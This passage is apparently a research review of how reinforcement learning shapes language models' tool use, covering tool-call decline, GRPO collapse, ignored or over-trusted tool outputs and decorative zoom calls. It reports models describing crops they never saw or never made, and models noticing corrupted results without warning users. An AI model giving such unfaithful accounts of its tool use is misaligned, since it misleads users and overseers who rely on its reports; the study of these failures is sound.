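In the working-code example, using starts 1.3 times as common as ignoring. With β at 0.1, the ratio ends at about 3.6, so ignoring remains fairly common. With β at 0.001, the value in R1-Code-Interpreter, using almost completely replaces ignoring. Kinds of response that succeed equally often keep their original proportions under the penalty, so any initial habit of decorative tool use would remain.

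Chance also plays a part, because the model learns from small groups of rollouts. If 10% of rollouts contain fabrication, a group of eight includes none of them about 43% of the time. The share of each kind of rollout can therefore change even when no kind has an advantage. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which the mix of a population changes through luck alone. The typical size of these fluctuations is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

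The checker that marks the answers can also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers. If it accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones for every kind of rollout, the measured gap in success rates between any two kinds is 70% of the true gap. This would slow selection without changing its direction. A checker that accepted wrong answers more often than right ones would reverse it, and Rad and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they corrupted the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model this badly. The effects of errors that favour one kind of rollout are harder to predict, because such errors can make that kind spread even if its answers are worse.

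Finally, the formula deals with one question at a time, whereas a model uses the same parameters for every question. R1-Code-Interpreter reports that plain GRPO improved scores by 27.4 points when training on a single task, but by only 3.3 points when training on 107 tasks with the same number of examples per task. The paper attributes this to the variety of tasks, which dilutes the learning signal, and to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. A model that learns to skip the tool on easy questions may also skip it on hard ones, and training will correct this only if some rollouts on the hard questions still use the tool and succeed.

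## When training makes a model stop calling its tool

An outcome reward should reduce tool calls when rollouts that use the tool succeed less often than direct answers, and increase them when those rollouts succeed more often. Researchers have seen both. Calls can also disappear because training breaks down, even when skipping the tool has no advantage.

### Calls fall in some runs and rise in others

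In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a visual model to write Python that crops or otherwise processes an image. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to instruction-tuned models such as Qwen2.5-VL, rollouts with code were correct less often than direct answers, and the model quickly converged to reasoning in plain text. We would expect this if training favors whichever approach is rewarded more often. But they mention the result only briefly, to explain why they added a cold start, and not as a controlled experiment.

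In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) saw tool calls increase. Their model solved Countdown puzzles, where the goal is to make a target number from three or four given numbers. For example, 99, 11, 46 and 48 make 44 as (99 − 11)/(48 − 46). They first trained the model on examples of calculator use, then rewarded it for its final expression using RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. Calculator calls rose from below one per rollout to about one, and accuracy on 1,024 new puzzles rose from 35.8% to 56.6%. A version without the calculator reached 50.6%.

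A model can call its tool more often without depending on it more. Where an example solution was already correct, Xu and Wang had added a calculator call to confirm it. In one rollout, the trained model solves the puzzle above by itself, works out that 88/2 is 44, and only then calls the calculator. It probably learned this order from the examples.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) report a larger increase in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a Python interpreter, following the ReTool recipe, and the model's tool calls on AIME questions rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per rollout. They point out that an outcome reward doesn't penalise tool calls, so even a tiny gain in accuracy favours making one.

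Visual models, by contrast, have tended to call their tools less as they train. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, took a model that could already zoom in on images and trained it on 1,200 questions about the 3D layout of scenes. The share of rollouts with a zoom fell from about 20% to 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%. The researchers had excluded rollouts that ran over the turn limit and used a version of the objective meant to reduce GRPO's bias towards short responses, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole drop in zooming. A model that could not zoom in either training or testing reached 58.1%. Early zooming may therefore have helped the first model learn to answer without zooming, though the difference is small.

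In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026), Shao, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 examples of tool use, then applied GRPO with a reward of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for format. The model had stopped calling its tools entirely by step 300 and was still not calling them at step 800, when it scored about 75% on V\*, a test of finding small details in images.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the model stopped calling its tools because direct answers earned a comparable reward in fewer turns. That doesn't fully explain the change, because when success rates are equal, training favors neither option on average. But using the tools was probably the worse option, since before reinforcement learning the tool-trained model scored lower on all six of their main benchmarks than the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B did when answering directly.

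They also trained a model that never received the images its calls produced, only a line of text saying the output had been skipped. After the same reinforcement learning, this model still made calls on 75% of test questions. A high call rate is therefore poor evidence that a tool's output is useful.

### How the example data affects which calls survive

In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the reward fixed and varied the cold start, the supervised training that comes before reinforcement learning. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a zoom tool and a Python interpreter, and built three sets of 2,000 examples. Each set had 750 zoom examples, 750 Python examples and the same 500 examples without a call. The tool examples contained one call each in the Low set, two or three in the Medium set, and at least four in the High set. The three sets had about the same total amount of text, which left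 less reasoning for each call in the High set. They trained a separate copy of the model on each set, then put all three through 32 GRPO updates on the same questions, with a reward only for correct answers.

The table shows the results on 6,431 test questions. The last column is accuracy with the tools available minus accuracy with the tools withheld, in percentage points. Arrows point from the value before reinforcement learning to the value after it.

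| Example set | Reasoning tokens before each call in the examples | Questions with a call | Accuracy with tools | Gap with and without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 623 | 67.7% → 75.0% | 59.3% → 67.7% | −0.3 → 0.0 |
| Medium | 302 | 58.5% → 20.8% | 47.4% → 67.7% | −14.7 → −2.9 |
| High | 161 | 50.6% → 5.4% | 43.5% → 66.2% | −20.1 → −2.7 |

The three models ended up with similar accuracy but very different tool-use habits. Before reinforcement learning, access to tools lowered the High model's accuracy by 20 points, so the outcome reward mostly removed a harmful habit. Hu and colleagues derive the same selection rule for calls as the two-kind formula above. In their idealised model, the success rate of rollouts with calls can rise even as these rollouts become rarer.

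The Low model, by contrast, called a tool on three quarters of the questions, but its overall accuracy was the same with or without tools. Tools did raise its score by 4.8 points on CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, but they lowered it by 3.4 points on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics.

Across the three sets, models kept calling the tool more when their training examples had more reasoning before each call. The rollouts that still used tools after training also tended to contain more reasoning. In the High model, the average reasoning before the first call grew from 266 to 385 tokens. But the sets also differed in the number of calls, so Hu and colleagues ran a further test within the High set. They kept only the 320 examples with the most reasoning per call, about a quarter of the training text, and made four training passes over them.

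After the same reinforcement learning, this filtered set gave 69.8% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for the full High set. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, call counts and lengths gave 68.4%, so the mix of examples accounts for much of the gain. In a more direct test, which used a filtered set twice as large, deleting the middle of the reasoning before each call but leaving the calls unchanged lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 65.9%.

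Filtering also changed how the tools affected accuracy. They raised the filtered model's accuracy by 1.2 points but lowered the unfiltered model's by 2.7. Without tools, the two models scored almost the same, at 68.6% and 68.9%.

It is less clear that filtering keeps a model calling its tool. In a longer run, both models had almost stopped by update 32, when the filtered model called its tool on 5.2% of questions and the High model on 2.1%. By update 64, the filtered model had recovered to 19.1% and the High model had fallen to 0.1%. These figures come from only one run per model, so the recovery needs to be replicated.

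Hu and colleagues then used another language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, to judge samples of rollouts that contained tool calls. The table shows its judgments of rollouts from after reinforcement learning. WeMath is another test of visual mathematics.

| What GPT-6.1-Sol judged | MathVista, High | MathVista, filtered | WeMath, High | WeMath, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first call was justified | 62.5% | 46.9% | 18.2% | 43.8% |
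| The call used a suitable tool and suitable arguments | 21.5% | 35.5% | 57.1% | 65.6% |
| The model correctly used a successful Python output | 41.9% | 71.3% | 58.5% | 84.2% |

The filtered model was better at making calls and using their results, but not consistently better at deciding when to call. Several first-call percentages are multiples of 1/32, which suggests small samples. Each model also contributed different questions.

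On MathVista, the High model's correct use of Python outputs rose from 7.7% before reinforcement learning to 41.9% afterwards, while on WeMath it fell from 64.3% to 58.5%. These judgements don't show that the outcome reward taught the model to disregard its tools.

*ASTER* (2026) reports that examples with many calls are a good starting point for reinforcement learning, which seems to conflict with the High result. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to having held the total text constant, so that more calls left less room for reasoning about each one. Making many calls may do no harm if the model reasons enough about each.

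### When training itself breaks down

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, offer a rival explanation for failed tool training. They trained Qwen2.5 models to answer factual questions with a search engine, using an outcome reward. Under GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 steps, with the reward falling to zero. They attribute the collapse to Lazy Likelihood Displacement, in which training fails to make correct rollouts more likely, or even makes them less likely.

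To detect it, they take a correct rollout and add up the change in log-probability of everything the model wrote:

Δ = Σₜ [ln π_new(yₜ) − ln π_old(yₜ)]

Here yₜ is what the model wrote in turn t, and π_old and π_new are the probabilities of yₜ before and after an update, given everything earlier in the rollout. A correct rollout has a positive advantage, so Δ should be clearly positive, but under Lazy Likelihood Displacement it is close to zero or negative.

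The selection formula can't produce this result because it treats the share of each kind of rollout as something training can adjust separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for every rollout. Suppose two rollouts make nearly the same good search, but one then misreads the result and gives a wrong answer. GRPO lowers the probability of everything the model wrote in the wrong rollout, including the search. Since the two searches have similar internal representations, the update also lowers the probability of the search in the correct rollout.

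The problem grows as the model improves at searching. By step 140, in about 60% of wrong rollouts, the first search retrieved the same documents as a correct rollout, so updates against these rollouts increasingly penalised good searches.

Search results make the problem worse because, as with SimpleTIR, the model writes less probable text after reading a tool's output, even though the output is masked. Improbable wrong rollouts produce larger corrections, which interfere more with correct rollouts. That lowers the model's confidence further and makes the next corrections larger. Deng and colleagues call this feedback loop a "death spiral".

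In their main example, the probability of correct rollouts first stayed flat while the reward rose. Between steps 60 and 120, the probability declined slowly and the reward kept rising. After about step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the updates became enormous, and the reward fell. The model eventually wrote nonsense. The researchers also took individual questions, applied one update and measured the change. Around steps 120 to 140, the update made correct rollouts less likely on more than half of the questions.

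Their remedy adds a penalty when an update lowers the total probability of a turn in a rollout with a zero or positive advantage, and leaves the outcome reward unchanged. With the penalty, training remained stable in all four models, and the average score of the 7-billion-parameter base model rose from 35.0% to 48.0%. The 35.0% comes from the best checkpoint before the collapse, so the collapse doesn't inflate the gain.

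Training can also make a model start tool calls without completing them. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on tasks with several tool calls. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the markers that open a call and end a turn became far too likely, until the model opened a call and immediately ended its turn. It still performed fairly well in tests with a different format, so it had not lost its underlying skill. In a log that counts only completed calls, this failure would look like a decision to stop using tools.

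In Xu and Wang's Countdown project, reward and calculator use also collapsed after about 30 steps of training with GRPO, while three other algorithms trained for at least 100 steps without collapsing. Xu and Wang attribute the collapse to the way GRPO scales rewards within each group. But their GRPO run also used a lower sampling temperature than their RLOO run, which made the model's choices less random, so the algorithm may not be the only cause.

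### Telling selection from breakdown

The change in accuracy is the most useful clue to the cause. In Hu and colleagues' idealised model of selection, overall accuracy A grows at a rate of A(1 − A), so it can never fall. Real training is noisier, but a reward that drops to zero needs an explanation other than selection. The table lists other differences to look for.

| Evidence | Skipping pays | Training breaks down |
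|---|---|---|
| Reward as calls disappear | Holds steady or rises | Falls sharply |
| What the model writes instead of a call | A complete direct answer | A malformed call or nonsense |
| Probability of correct rollouts | Rises | Stalls, then falls |
| Size of updates and randomness of the model's word choices | No explosion | Both can rise sharply |
| Same reward with a more stable algorithm | Calls still decline | Tool use survives |

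The number of calls alone can be misleading. In Deng and colleagues' runs, the rate of valid searches stayed nearly constant while the model was becoming unstable, so a developer watching only that rate would have missed the problem. The decline in Kim and colleagues' zoom calls looks more like the model becoming selective, because accuracy rose as the calls disappeared.

A direct test would be to have a checkpoint from before the decline in calls answer the same questions with and without tools. If direct answers already succeed more often at that point, selection should reduce tool calls. Hu and colleagues' comparison comes close to this test, but their models could still choose not to call a tool when tools were available.

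Both processes can affect the same project. Even with Deng and colleagues' penalty, the 3-billion-parameter base model tended to search only once. A variant that protected the final answer less strongly than the searches and reasoning encouraged more searching and raised the average score from 36.0% to 44.0%. Stable training therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use its tool enough.

### When skipping is a saving and when it removes a check

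Zeng and colleagues give a condition for when a call is worth making:

P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool) > (λ/R) · (cost with tool − cost without tool)

R is the value of a correct answer and λ is the weight given to cost. If a correct answer is worth 1 and the weighted extra cost of a call is 0.02, the tool must raise the chance of a correct answer by more than two percentage points for the call to be worthwhile. A pure outcome reward sets λ to zero.

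Many calls fail this test. When Zeng and colleagues continued training with a small penalty for each call, their 7-billion-parameter model cut its calls from 2.2 to 0.3 per question on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while its accuracy stayed at about 92%. On the harder AIME 2024 questions, calls fell from 4.5 to 2.3 and accuracy from 40.0% to 35.8%, so some of the dropped calls may have been worth keeping.

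They also report that tools lowered the accuracy of four models trained with reinforcement learning from 93.2% to 89.9% on easy questions, and raised it from 18.3% to 29.1% on hard ones. But they classified questions as easy or hard using the same tool-free scores they used as the baseline. Questions on which a model had been lucky would count as easy and tend to score lower the next time, with or without a tool. Some of the pattern is therefore probably a statistical artefact.

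A model that skips its tool also has to distinguish questions it can answer without the tool from those it can't. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it answered correctly more than 90% of the time without tools, yet often made no call on questions it answered correctly less than 20% of the time. Skipping the tool on those hard questions can hurt performance, as losing it did in Koplow and colleagues' logical-rule task.

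Zeng and colleagues' condition includes only the chance of a correct answer and the resources used to get it, not how a tool call helps someone check the work. Suppose a model totals 1,000 ledgers and gets ten wrong whether or not it uses Python. If it runs a program for each ledger, an accountant can rerun the programs, look for missing entries and compare the outputs with the reported totals. If it answers directly, the accountant has to redo the sums to find the ten mistakes. An outcome reward gives both methods the same score because it is computed from the answer key, which the accountant doesn't have.

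## When a model runs code and disregards the result

A model can call its tool, receive the right result and still answer with something else. Xu and colleagues give an example from a model with a Python interpreter. The question concerns the shortest distance a from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9, and asks for a². The squared distance to a point on the curve is

x² + (x²/2 − 9)² = x⁴/4 − 8x² + 81

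This is smallest when x² = 16, so the answer is 17. The model had reached 18 in its own reasoning, and it still answered 18 after its program returned 17.

Xu and colleagues use the label "Tool Ignored" when a model gets a question wrong because it keeps its own answer instead of the tool's correct output. The label also covers cases where the model considers the output but rejects it for a bad reason, which is not strictly ignoring it.

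### An audit of 32,000 solutions

To find out how common the failure is, Xu and colleagues examined open models trained with reinforcement learning to use Python, including ToRL, ReTool and SimpleTIR. They used a language model to judge more than 32,000 solutions. The judge was given the question, the correct answer, a reference solution and the full response, and reported whether the reasoning contradicted a Python output and, if so, which of the two the response followed.

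Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers contained such a contradiction, and in over half of the conflicts the model stuck with its own reasoning. In a second analysis of four models on four sets of questions, Tool Ignored made up at least 15% of the errors for every model on every set.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models systematically prefer their own reasoning to the tool, but wrong answers alone can't establish that. Suppose a model meets 100 conflicts, the tool is right in 80 of them and the model's reasoning is right in the other 20, and the model picks the right side three quarters of the time in both cases. It follows the tool in 65 of the 100 conflicts, so it has no bias towards its own reasoning. Yet 20 of its 25 mistakes come from keeping its own answer, because the tool was usually right. A better measure would be how often the model rejected the tool's output across all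 conflicts in which the tool was right, including those the model resolved correctly.

The labels are also rough. To detect Tool Ignored, the judge is instructed to check whether the Python result was correct, not whether the model disregarded it. When the final answer is wrong, the model has often disregarded a correct result, but not always. If a program correctly solves for x and the model then makes a mistake converting x into the final answer, the judge could call the Python result correct, and the case would count as Tool Ignored even though the model used the result. Xu and colleagues don't name the judge or compare its labels with human ones. The 15% figure could therefore be too high, though the failure clearly does occur.

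### Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration

Their remedy, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, works while the model is answering and needs no further training. It rests on the idea that a model writes code more confidently when the reasoning behind the code is sound. When the model finishes a program, the software pauses it and computes a confidence score:

C = (∏ᵢ max p(cᵢ))^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the program, and max p(cᵢ) is the highest probability the model assigned to any token at position i. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a few very uncertain tokens can lower it sharply.

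The software then adds one of two instructions to the rollout, written as if they were the model's own thoughts. If C is at least 0.96, the instruction expresses great confidence in the code and ends "i should believe the code execution result". If C is lower, it expresses no confidence and suggests improving the code or changing the line of reasoning.

For example, suppose a program has 20 tokens, with a top probability of 0.99 at 19 positions and 0.5 at the other. C is about 0.957, so the model is told to rethink. If the program has 40 tokens, with 39 at 0.99 and one at 0.5, C is about 0.973 and the model is told to trust the result. One uncertain choice can ruin either program, but it lowers C less in the longer one.

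Xu and colleagues support the idea with a separate model for grading reasoning steps, which gave higher grades to the reasoning before high-confidence code. They also varied the threshold and found little difference between 0.93 and 0.98. Much lower thresholds, under which the model was told to trust nearly every output, reduced accuracy considerably. Many outputs evidently deserve doubt, so telling a model always to believe its tool would be a poor fix.

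The method raised the average score of each of the eight models tested by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. The table shows the gains for four of them.

| Model | MATH500 | Minerva | Olympiad | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL-7B | +2.6 | +10.3 | +2.5 | +3.4 | +7.5 | 54.8 → 60.0 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | +1.1 | +16.6 | +1.8 | +3.3 | +2.5 | 56.3 → 61.3 |
| SimpleTIR-32B | +3.0 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +6.7 | +5.0 | 60.6 → 64.7 |
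| ReTool-32B | +2.8 | +6.3 | +2.4 | +13.4 | +12.5 | 61.7 → 69.2 |

Most of the average gains come largely from one or two benchmarks, but no single benchmark accounts for the gains in every model. Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, contributed the most for all four models with 7 billion parameters, including about two thirds of SimpleTIR-7B's total gain. More than two thirds of ReTool-32B's gain came from AIME and AMC, which are small benchmarks. Its gains were equivalent to about four of the 30 questions on AIME and five of the 40 on AMC.

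ReTool's starting score also looks low. It scored 53.3% on AIME 2024 before the remedy and 66.7% with it, but the ReTool project had reported 67.0% without the remedy. SimpleTIR-32B also started low, at 50.0% against a published 59.9%, and reached 56.7% with the remedy. Differences in sampling or software could explain the low starting scores. The remedy may still help in a better-tuned set-up, but perhaps by less.

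Some of the improvement probably comes from models using correct tool outputs, because the share of errors labelled Tool Ignored fell substantially. Responses also became 5% to 11% shorter in the four models with reported lengths, so extra reasoning is unlikely to explain the higher scores.

### When the code fails to run

Sometimes a model has no result to use because its program crashes. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* that crashes may even be useful, because an error message gives the model information it couldn't have produced by itself and prompts it to revise its work. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to use Python, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then sampled 16 responses to each of the 60 questions in AIME 2024 and 2025. Of the 345 correct responses, 39.4% contained code that failed to run.

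Their percentages imply these approximate counts:

| Code in the response | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it ran | 209 | 221 | 49% |
| Some failed, but the last program ran | 17 | 26 | 40% |
| The last program failed | 119 | 368 | 24% |

Responses in which the model recovered from a failure and finished with working code were correct 40% of the time, slightly above the 36% average for all responses. This fits the idea that error messages can help, but it rests on only 17 correct responses. In the other 119 correct responses with failing code, the last program failed, so the answer came from the model's own reasoning or from an earlier program. An error message might have prompted useful rethinking there too, but the counts can't show it. Harder questions probably also produce more crashes, which makes the rows hard to compare.

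In 36.0% of the wrong responses, every program ran without an error. Bai and colleagues attribute these wrong responses to programs with flawed logic, and the published version of their paper adds that models often accept such outputs without scrutiny. But a response that ignored a *correct* output would fall into the same group, so separating the two errors would require checking whether each output was correct. Xu and colleagues later tested this same model, under the name Effective TIR-7B, as part of their work on ignored results.

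*From Proof to Program* (2026) reports that tools raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points, but that models' reasoning became less coherent as they called tools more often. Errors shifted from arithmetic towards faulty logic and assumptions, which a program does not fix even when it runs correctly.

### Trusting a tool that is wrong

A model that always accepted its tool's output would never commit the Tool Ignored error, but it would repeat every mistake the tool made. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 general-purpose models for this opposite error, accepting output that is wrong. The code interpreter test used 300 arithmetic problems with one operation each, such as a division or a logarithm. The model's program ran normally, but the researchers' software altered every number in the output before the model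 received it. In the milder version, the software multiplied or divided each number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and on half of the problems it also reversed the sign.

On average, the models gave an altered number as their answer in 35.5% of runs. They could usually solve the problems without the tool, with an average accuracy of 85.3%. Even on problems that a model had solved without the tool in at least two of three attempts, it gave an altered number 33.5% of the time. The overall rate ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer 30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano, which could solve 93.6% of the problems without the tool.

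The models gave the altered number in 56.3% of runs when it had the right sign, but in only 14.7% when the sign was reversed. They also gave it less often on additions (13.0%) than on logarithms (57.1%), which are much harder to check mentally. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with awkward numbers, seven models gave the altered number in 21.5% of runs.

Accepting the interpreter's number is often reasonable, because a working Python interpreter almost never gets a division wrong, whereas language models do. The prompt also told the models to use the tool. The factor that altered the results stayed the same throughout each problem, so a model that reran a calculation would have seen the same wrong number and might have taken it as confirmation.

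Some models noticed a problem but rarely or never warned the user, which is harder to defend. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of two Qwen3 thinking models in runs where they gave an altered number. The smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these runs and contained the correct value in 73.0%. For the larger model, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%. Yet the smaller model warned the user in none of its 355 runs, and the larger one in only 12 of 173.

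The number's source seemed to matter a great deal. Six of the models gave the wrong number in 40.2% of runs when it came from the interpreter, but in 1.8% when the user supplied it in the prompt. The two set-ups also differed in whether the model had a tool, so the source may not explain the whole gap.

The experiment also tests for decorative calls on a large scale. A model that repeats an altered number has clearly used the output, whereas the model that answered 18 after receiving 17 failed to use a good one. Nearly every model made more calls when the outputs were wrong, so the calls in runs with correct answers may not have been decorative either.

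Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration could make this opposite error worse. Its confidence score depends only on the code, which was usually simple in these tests, so a model that wrote a correct program with high confidence would be told to trust the result, no matter how badly it had been corrupted. Yang and colleagues tested an instruction that does take the output into account. The model is told to run a substantially different check if a result conflicts with what it knows or can work out. Across six models, this reduced the use of altered numbers from 40.2% to 30.4%, while accuracy with correct outputs stayed at almost 100%.

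### Whether reinforcement learning caused either error

Xu and colleagues audited models only after reinforcement learning, so the audit can't show whether training made them more likely to ignore correct results. The researchers leave the question of how the problem arises in training to future work.

Comparing models with and without this tool training looks feasible. The study's code repository, *ATTC Tool-integrated Reasoning*, lists prompt settings for three Qwen models without it, although the study reports no results for them. One of the three, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is the model the ReTool project started from. A good test would also include ReTool after its cold start, because the example solutions used at that stage might have taught it to disregard outputs.

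Such a test would need to count how often a model ignores a correct output, rather than the share of its errors that result from doing so. Suppose that before training, a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong, 50 of them because it ignored a correct output. After training, it gets 200 wrong, 40 of them for that reason. The share of errors caused by ignoring a correct output has doubled from 10% to 20%, although the model now does this less often.

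Prompts may also contribute. SimpleTIR's prompt describes the result of running code as "only auxiliary" and adds "you can choose to believe or not believe it". The prompts for ToRL and ReTool contain no such statement. Yang and colleagues gave their models the opposite instruction, which may partly explain why those models seem to trust results so much more. The problems differed too. On a competition question, an output can be wrong because the model's program takes the wrong approach, so doubting it makes more sense than doubting a one-line division.

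In principle, a reward for correct answers should discourage the Tool Ignored error, because a rollout that uses the code's 17 scores higher than one that keeps 18. But early in training, while a model's code is still buggy, the same reward could teach it to keep its own answers, and that habit might persist after the code improves. The audit can't test this explanation. The before-and-after evidence from PRIOR is mixed, since the model trained on many-call examples got better at using Python outputs on one benchmark and slightly worse on another.

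Yang and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly, although they studied whether models trust false web search results, not whether they disregard correct results from code. They trained three models with GRPO on 452 questions, rewarding only correct answers. Each question appeared once with correct search results and once with corrupted ones, so the reward should have favoured resisting false information. The table shows how often each model repeated the false information in a separate test.

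| Model | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83.1% | 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% | 68.1% |

All three changes are within the margin of error. The training was light, with only 226 updates to a small set of added weights. Each rollout began with the search results already in the context. Each question had only four rollouts, and a group in which all four accepted the false information would have provided no training signal.

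## Visual tool calls that do not affect the answer

Zooming in on images is well suited to testing whether an answer depends on a tool's output. The model still has the whole image after receiving a crop, so it can answer from either. Researchers can also replace the crop with one from the wrong part of the image, which still looks like an ordinary result. V\* annotations mark where each target is, so researchers can check whether the replacement shows it. All V\* questions are multiple-choice, and there are only 191, so each accounts for about half a percentage point of accuracy.

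Much of the evidence concerns DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, the two zooming models whose rewards include a bonus for using the tool.

### Crops that miss the target

The simplest audit is to check what the crops show, without altering them. For each V\* question that a model answered correctly, Hou and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether any of the model's crops showed an object mentioned in the question. At least one crop did for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's.

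This rule is lenient in some ways, since it requires only one good crop out of several and only one object out of two. But it counts a correct answer without any crop as a failure. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* reports that Pixel Reasoner zooms in on only 76% of V\* questions, so part of its low score comes from not cropping at all rather than from cropping the wrong region.

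On larger images, relevant crops became rare, though most answers were still correct. DeepEyes answered 69.1% of HR-Bench 8K questions correctly, but figures from Hou and colleagues imply that only about a tenth of those correct answers came with a relevant crop.

Human annotators in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* also found many badly aimed crops. They judged that the first crop on V\* showed the target in 66.3% of cases for DeepEyes and 52.4% for Pixel Reasoner. These figures include cases with wrong answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the 57% and 43%. An automatic judge agreed only moderately with the annotators about what these crops showed, so GPT-4o's percentages may also be rough.

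A model can crop the right part of an image without using the crop to answer. To zoom in on a cart, for example, it has to find the cart in the full image, and by then it may already have identified the cart as green. A badly aimed crop can still be useful if the model detects the mistake and looks elsewhere.

Hou and colleagues therefore also replaced every crop with a random one that didn't overlap it. DeepEyes changed its final answer on 5.2% of V\* questions (about ten) and Pixel Reasoner on 1.0% (about two). Pixel Reasoner's written reasoning changed more often, on 28.3% of questions, so the model sometimes responded to the new crop without changing its answer.

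### Replacing the first crop

The crop test in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* examines what a model writes immediately after zooming in. The researchers ran each model on V\* three times, kept each rollout up to the first zoom, and replaced the returned image. The table shows how often another language model judged that the next piece of reasoning treated the target as visible.

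| Image the model received | DeepEyes | Pixel Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Crop centred on the target | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Random crop without the target | 98.8% | 56.9% |
| Plain grey image | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Plain black image | 98.0% | 95.1% |

DeepEyes almost always wrote as if the target were visible, regardless of the crop it received. Its descriptions therefore carry practically no information about the crop.

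Pixel Reasoner's results are stranger, because its output expressed doubt about a random crop far more often than about a black rectangle. Perhaps only the random crop contains things that contradict the model's expectations. Either way, Pixel Reasoner's output does depend on the crop to some extent. CodeV made the opposite error, which the test can also detect. It usually wrote that it could not see a target that was there.

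Four people checked a sample of the responses without knowing which model had written them. On replaced images, the automatic judge agreed with them 95.6% of the time. They also found that after a crop of the wrong region, DeepEyes carried on as if the target were there in 90.9% of cases and never zoomed in again. Pixel Reasoner carried on in 85.3% and zoomed in again in 5.9%. After a grey or black image, both models always carried on.

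These results mainly concern the model's account of its tool use and don't measure the effect on the final answer. The full image is still in the context, so a model that writes "the glove is blue" after the zoom returns a black rectangle could be correctly describing the full image. Its account of the zoom is misleading, but its answer may be well founded.

DeepEyes's answer rarely seems to depend on the crop either. On 88.0% of V\* questions, it stated or clearly implied an answer before the crop arrived, and in 95.2% of those cases its final answer was the same. In one rollout, it wrote that a cart was green and chose the option "green" before zooming in.

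Pixel Reasoner gave an answer in advance on only 21.8% of questions, so early commitment can't explain most of its errors. While writing its next response, it placed 6.0% of its attention (the weights a model gives to earlier parts of its context) on the crop, compared with 0.7% for DeepEyes. Attention is only a rough measure of how much the crop influences the response, but these figures fit the other results.

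### A causal graph of zooming

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on the answer itself. They describe a zoom with a causal graph of five variables: the image I, the question Q, the model's request to zoom T, the returned crop O and the answer Y. There are three kinds of path to the answer:

- **(I, Q) → Y:** the model answers from the whole image.
- **T → O → Y:** the request determines the crop, and the content of the crop informs the answer.
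- **T → Y:** the act of zooming changes the answer regardless of what comes back, for instance by making the model more confident in its first guess.

Only the path through O represents real reliance on the tool. A gain in accuracy could come from either path that starts at T, so comparing scores with and without the tool can't separate the two paths. Wang and colleagues therefore intervened at three levels. At the policy level, they turned the tool on or off. At the trajectory level, they replaced every crop in a rollout with a random crop of the same shape. At the step level, they replaced one crop and kept everything before it the same.

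The table gives the results of the first two interventions on V\*. Arrows point from the number of calls with real crops to the number with random crops.

| Model | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool | Accuracy with random crops | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 → 0.9 |
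| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 → 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 → 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 → 9.1 |

On V\*, DeepEyes was no more accurate with its cropping tool than without it, and replacing its crops with random ones did not lower its accuracy. On four other sets of questions, random crops changed its accuracy by at most 1.6 points. DeepEyes makes about one call per question, so most of those calls appear not to affect the answer.

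Thyme, which crops images by writing Python, was almost as insensitive to random crops, but it makes only about one call for every ten questions, so there were few crops to randomize. Hou and colleagues also found that fewer than 10% of its rollouts called a visual tool, and that it often reasoned about a "cropped image" without having cropped anything. Thyme's results are therefore evidence that it skips tool calls, not that the calls it makes have no effect on its answers.

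Pixel Reasoner lost only two points on V\* but 15.1 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a broader test with real-world images. The tool had raised its accuracy on that test by 10 points. Its crops clearly matter for some questions.

### Why accuracy collapses with random crops

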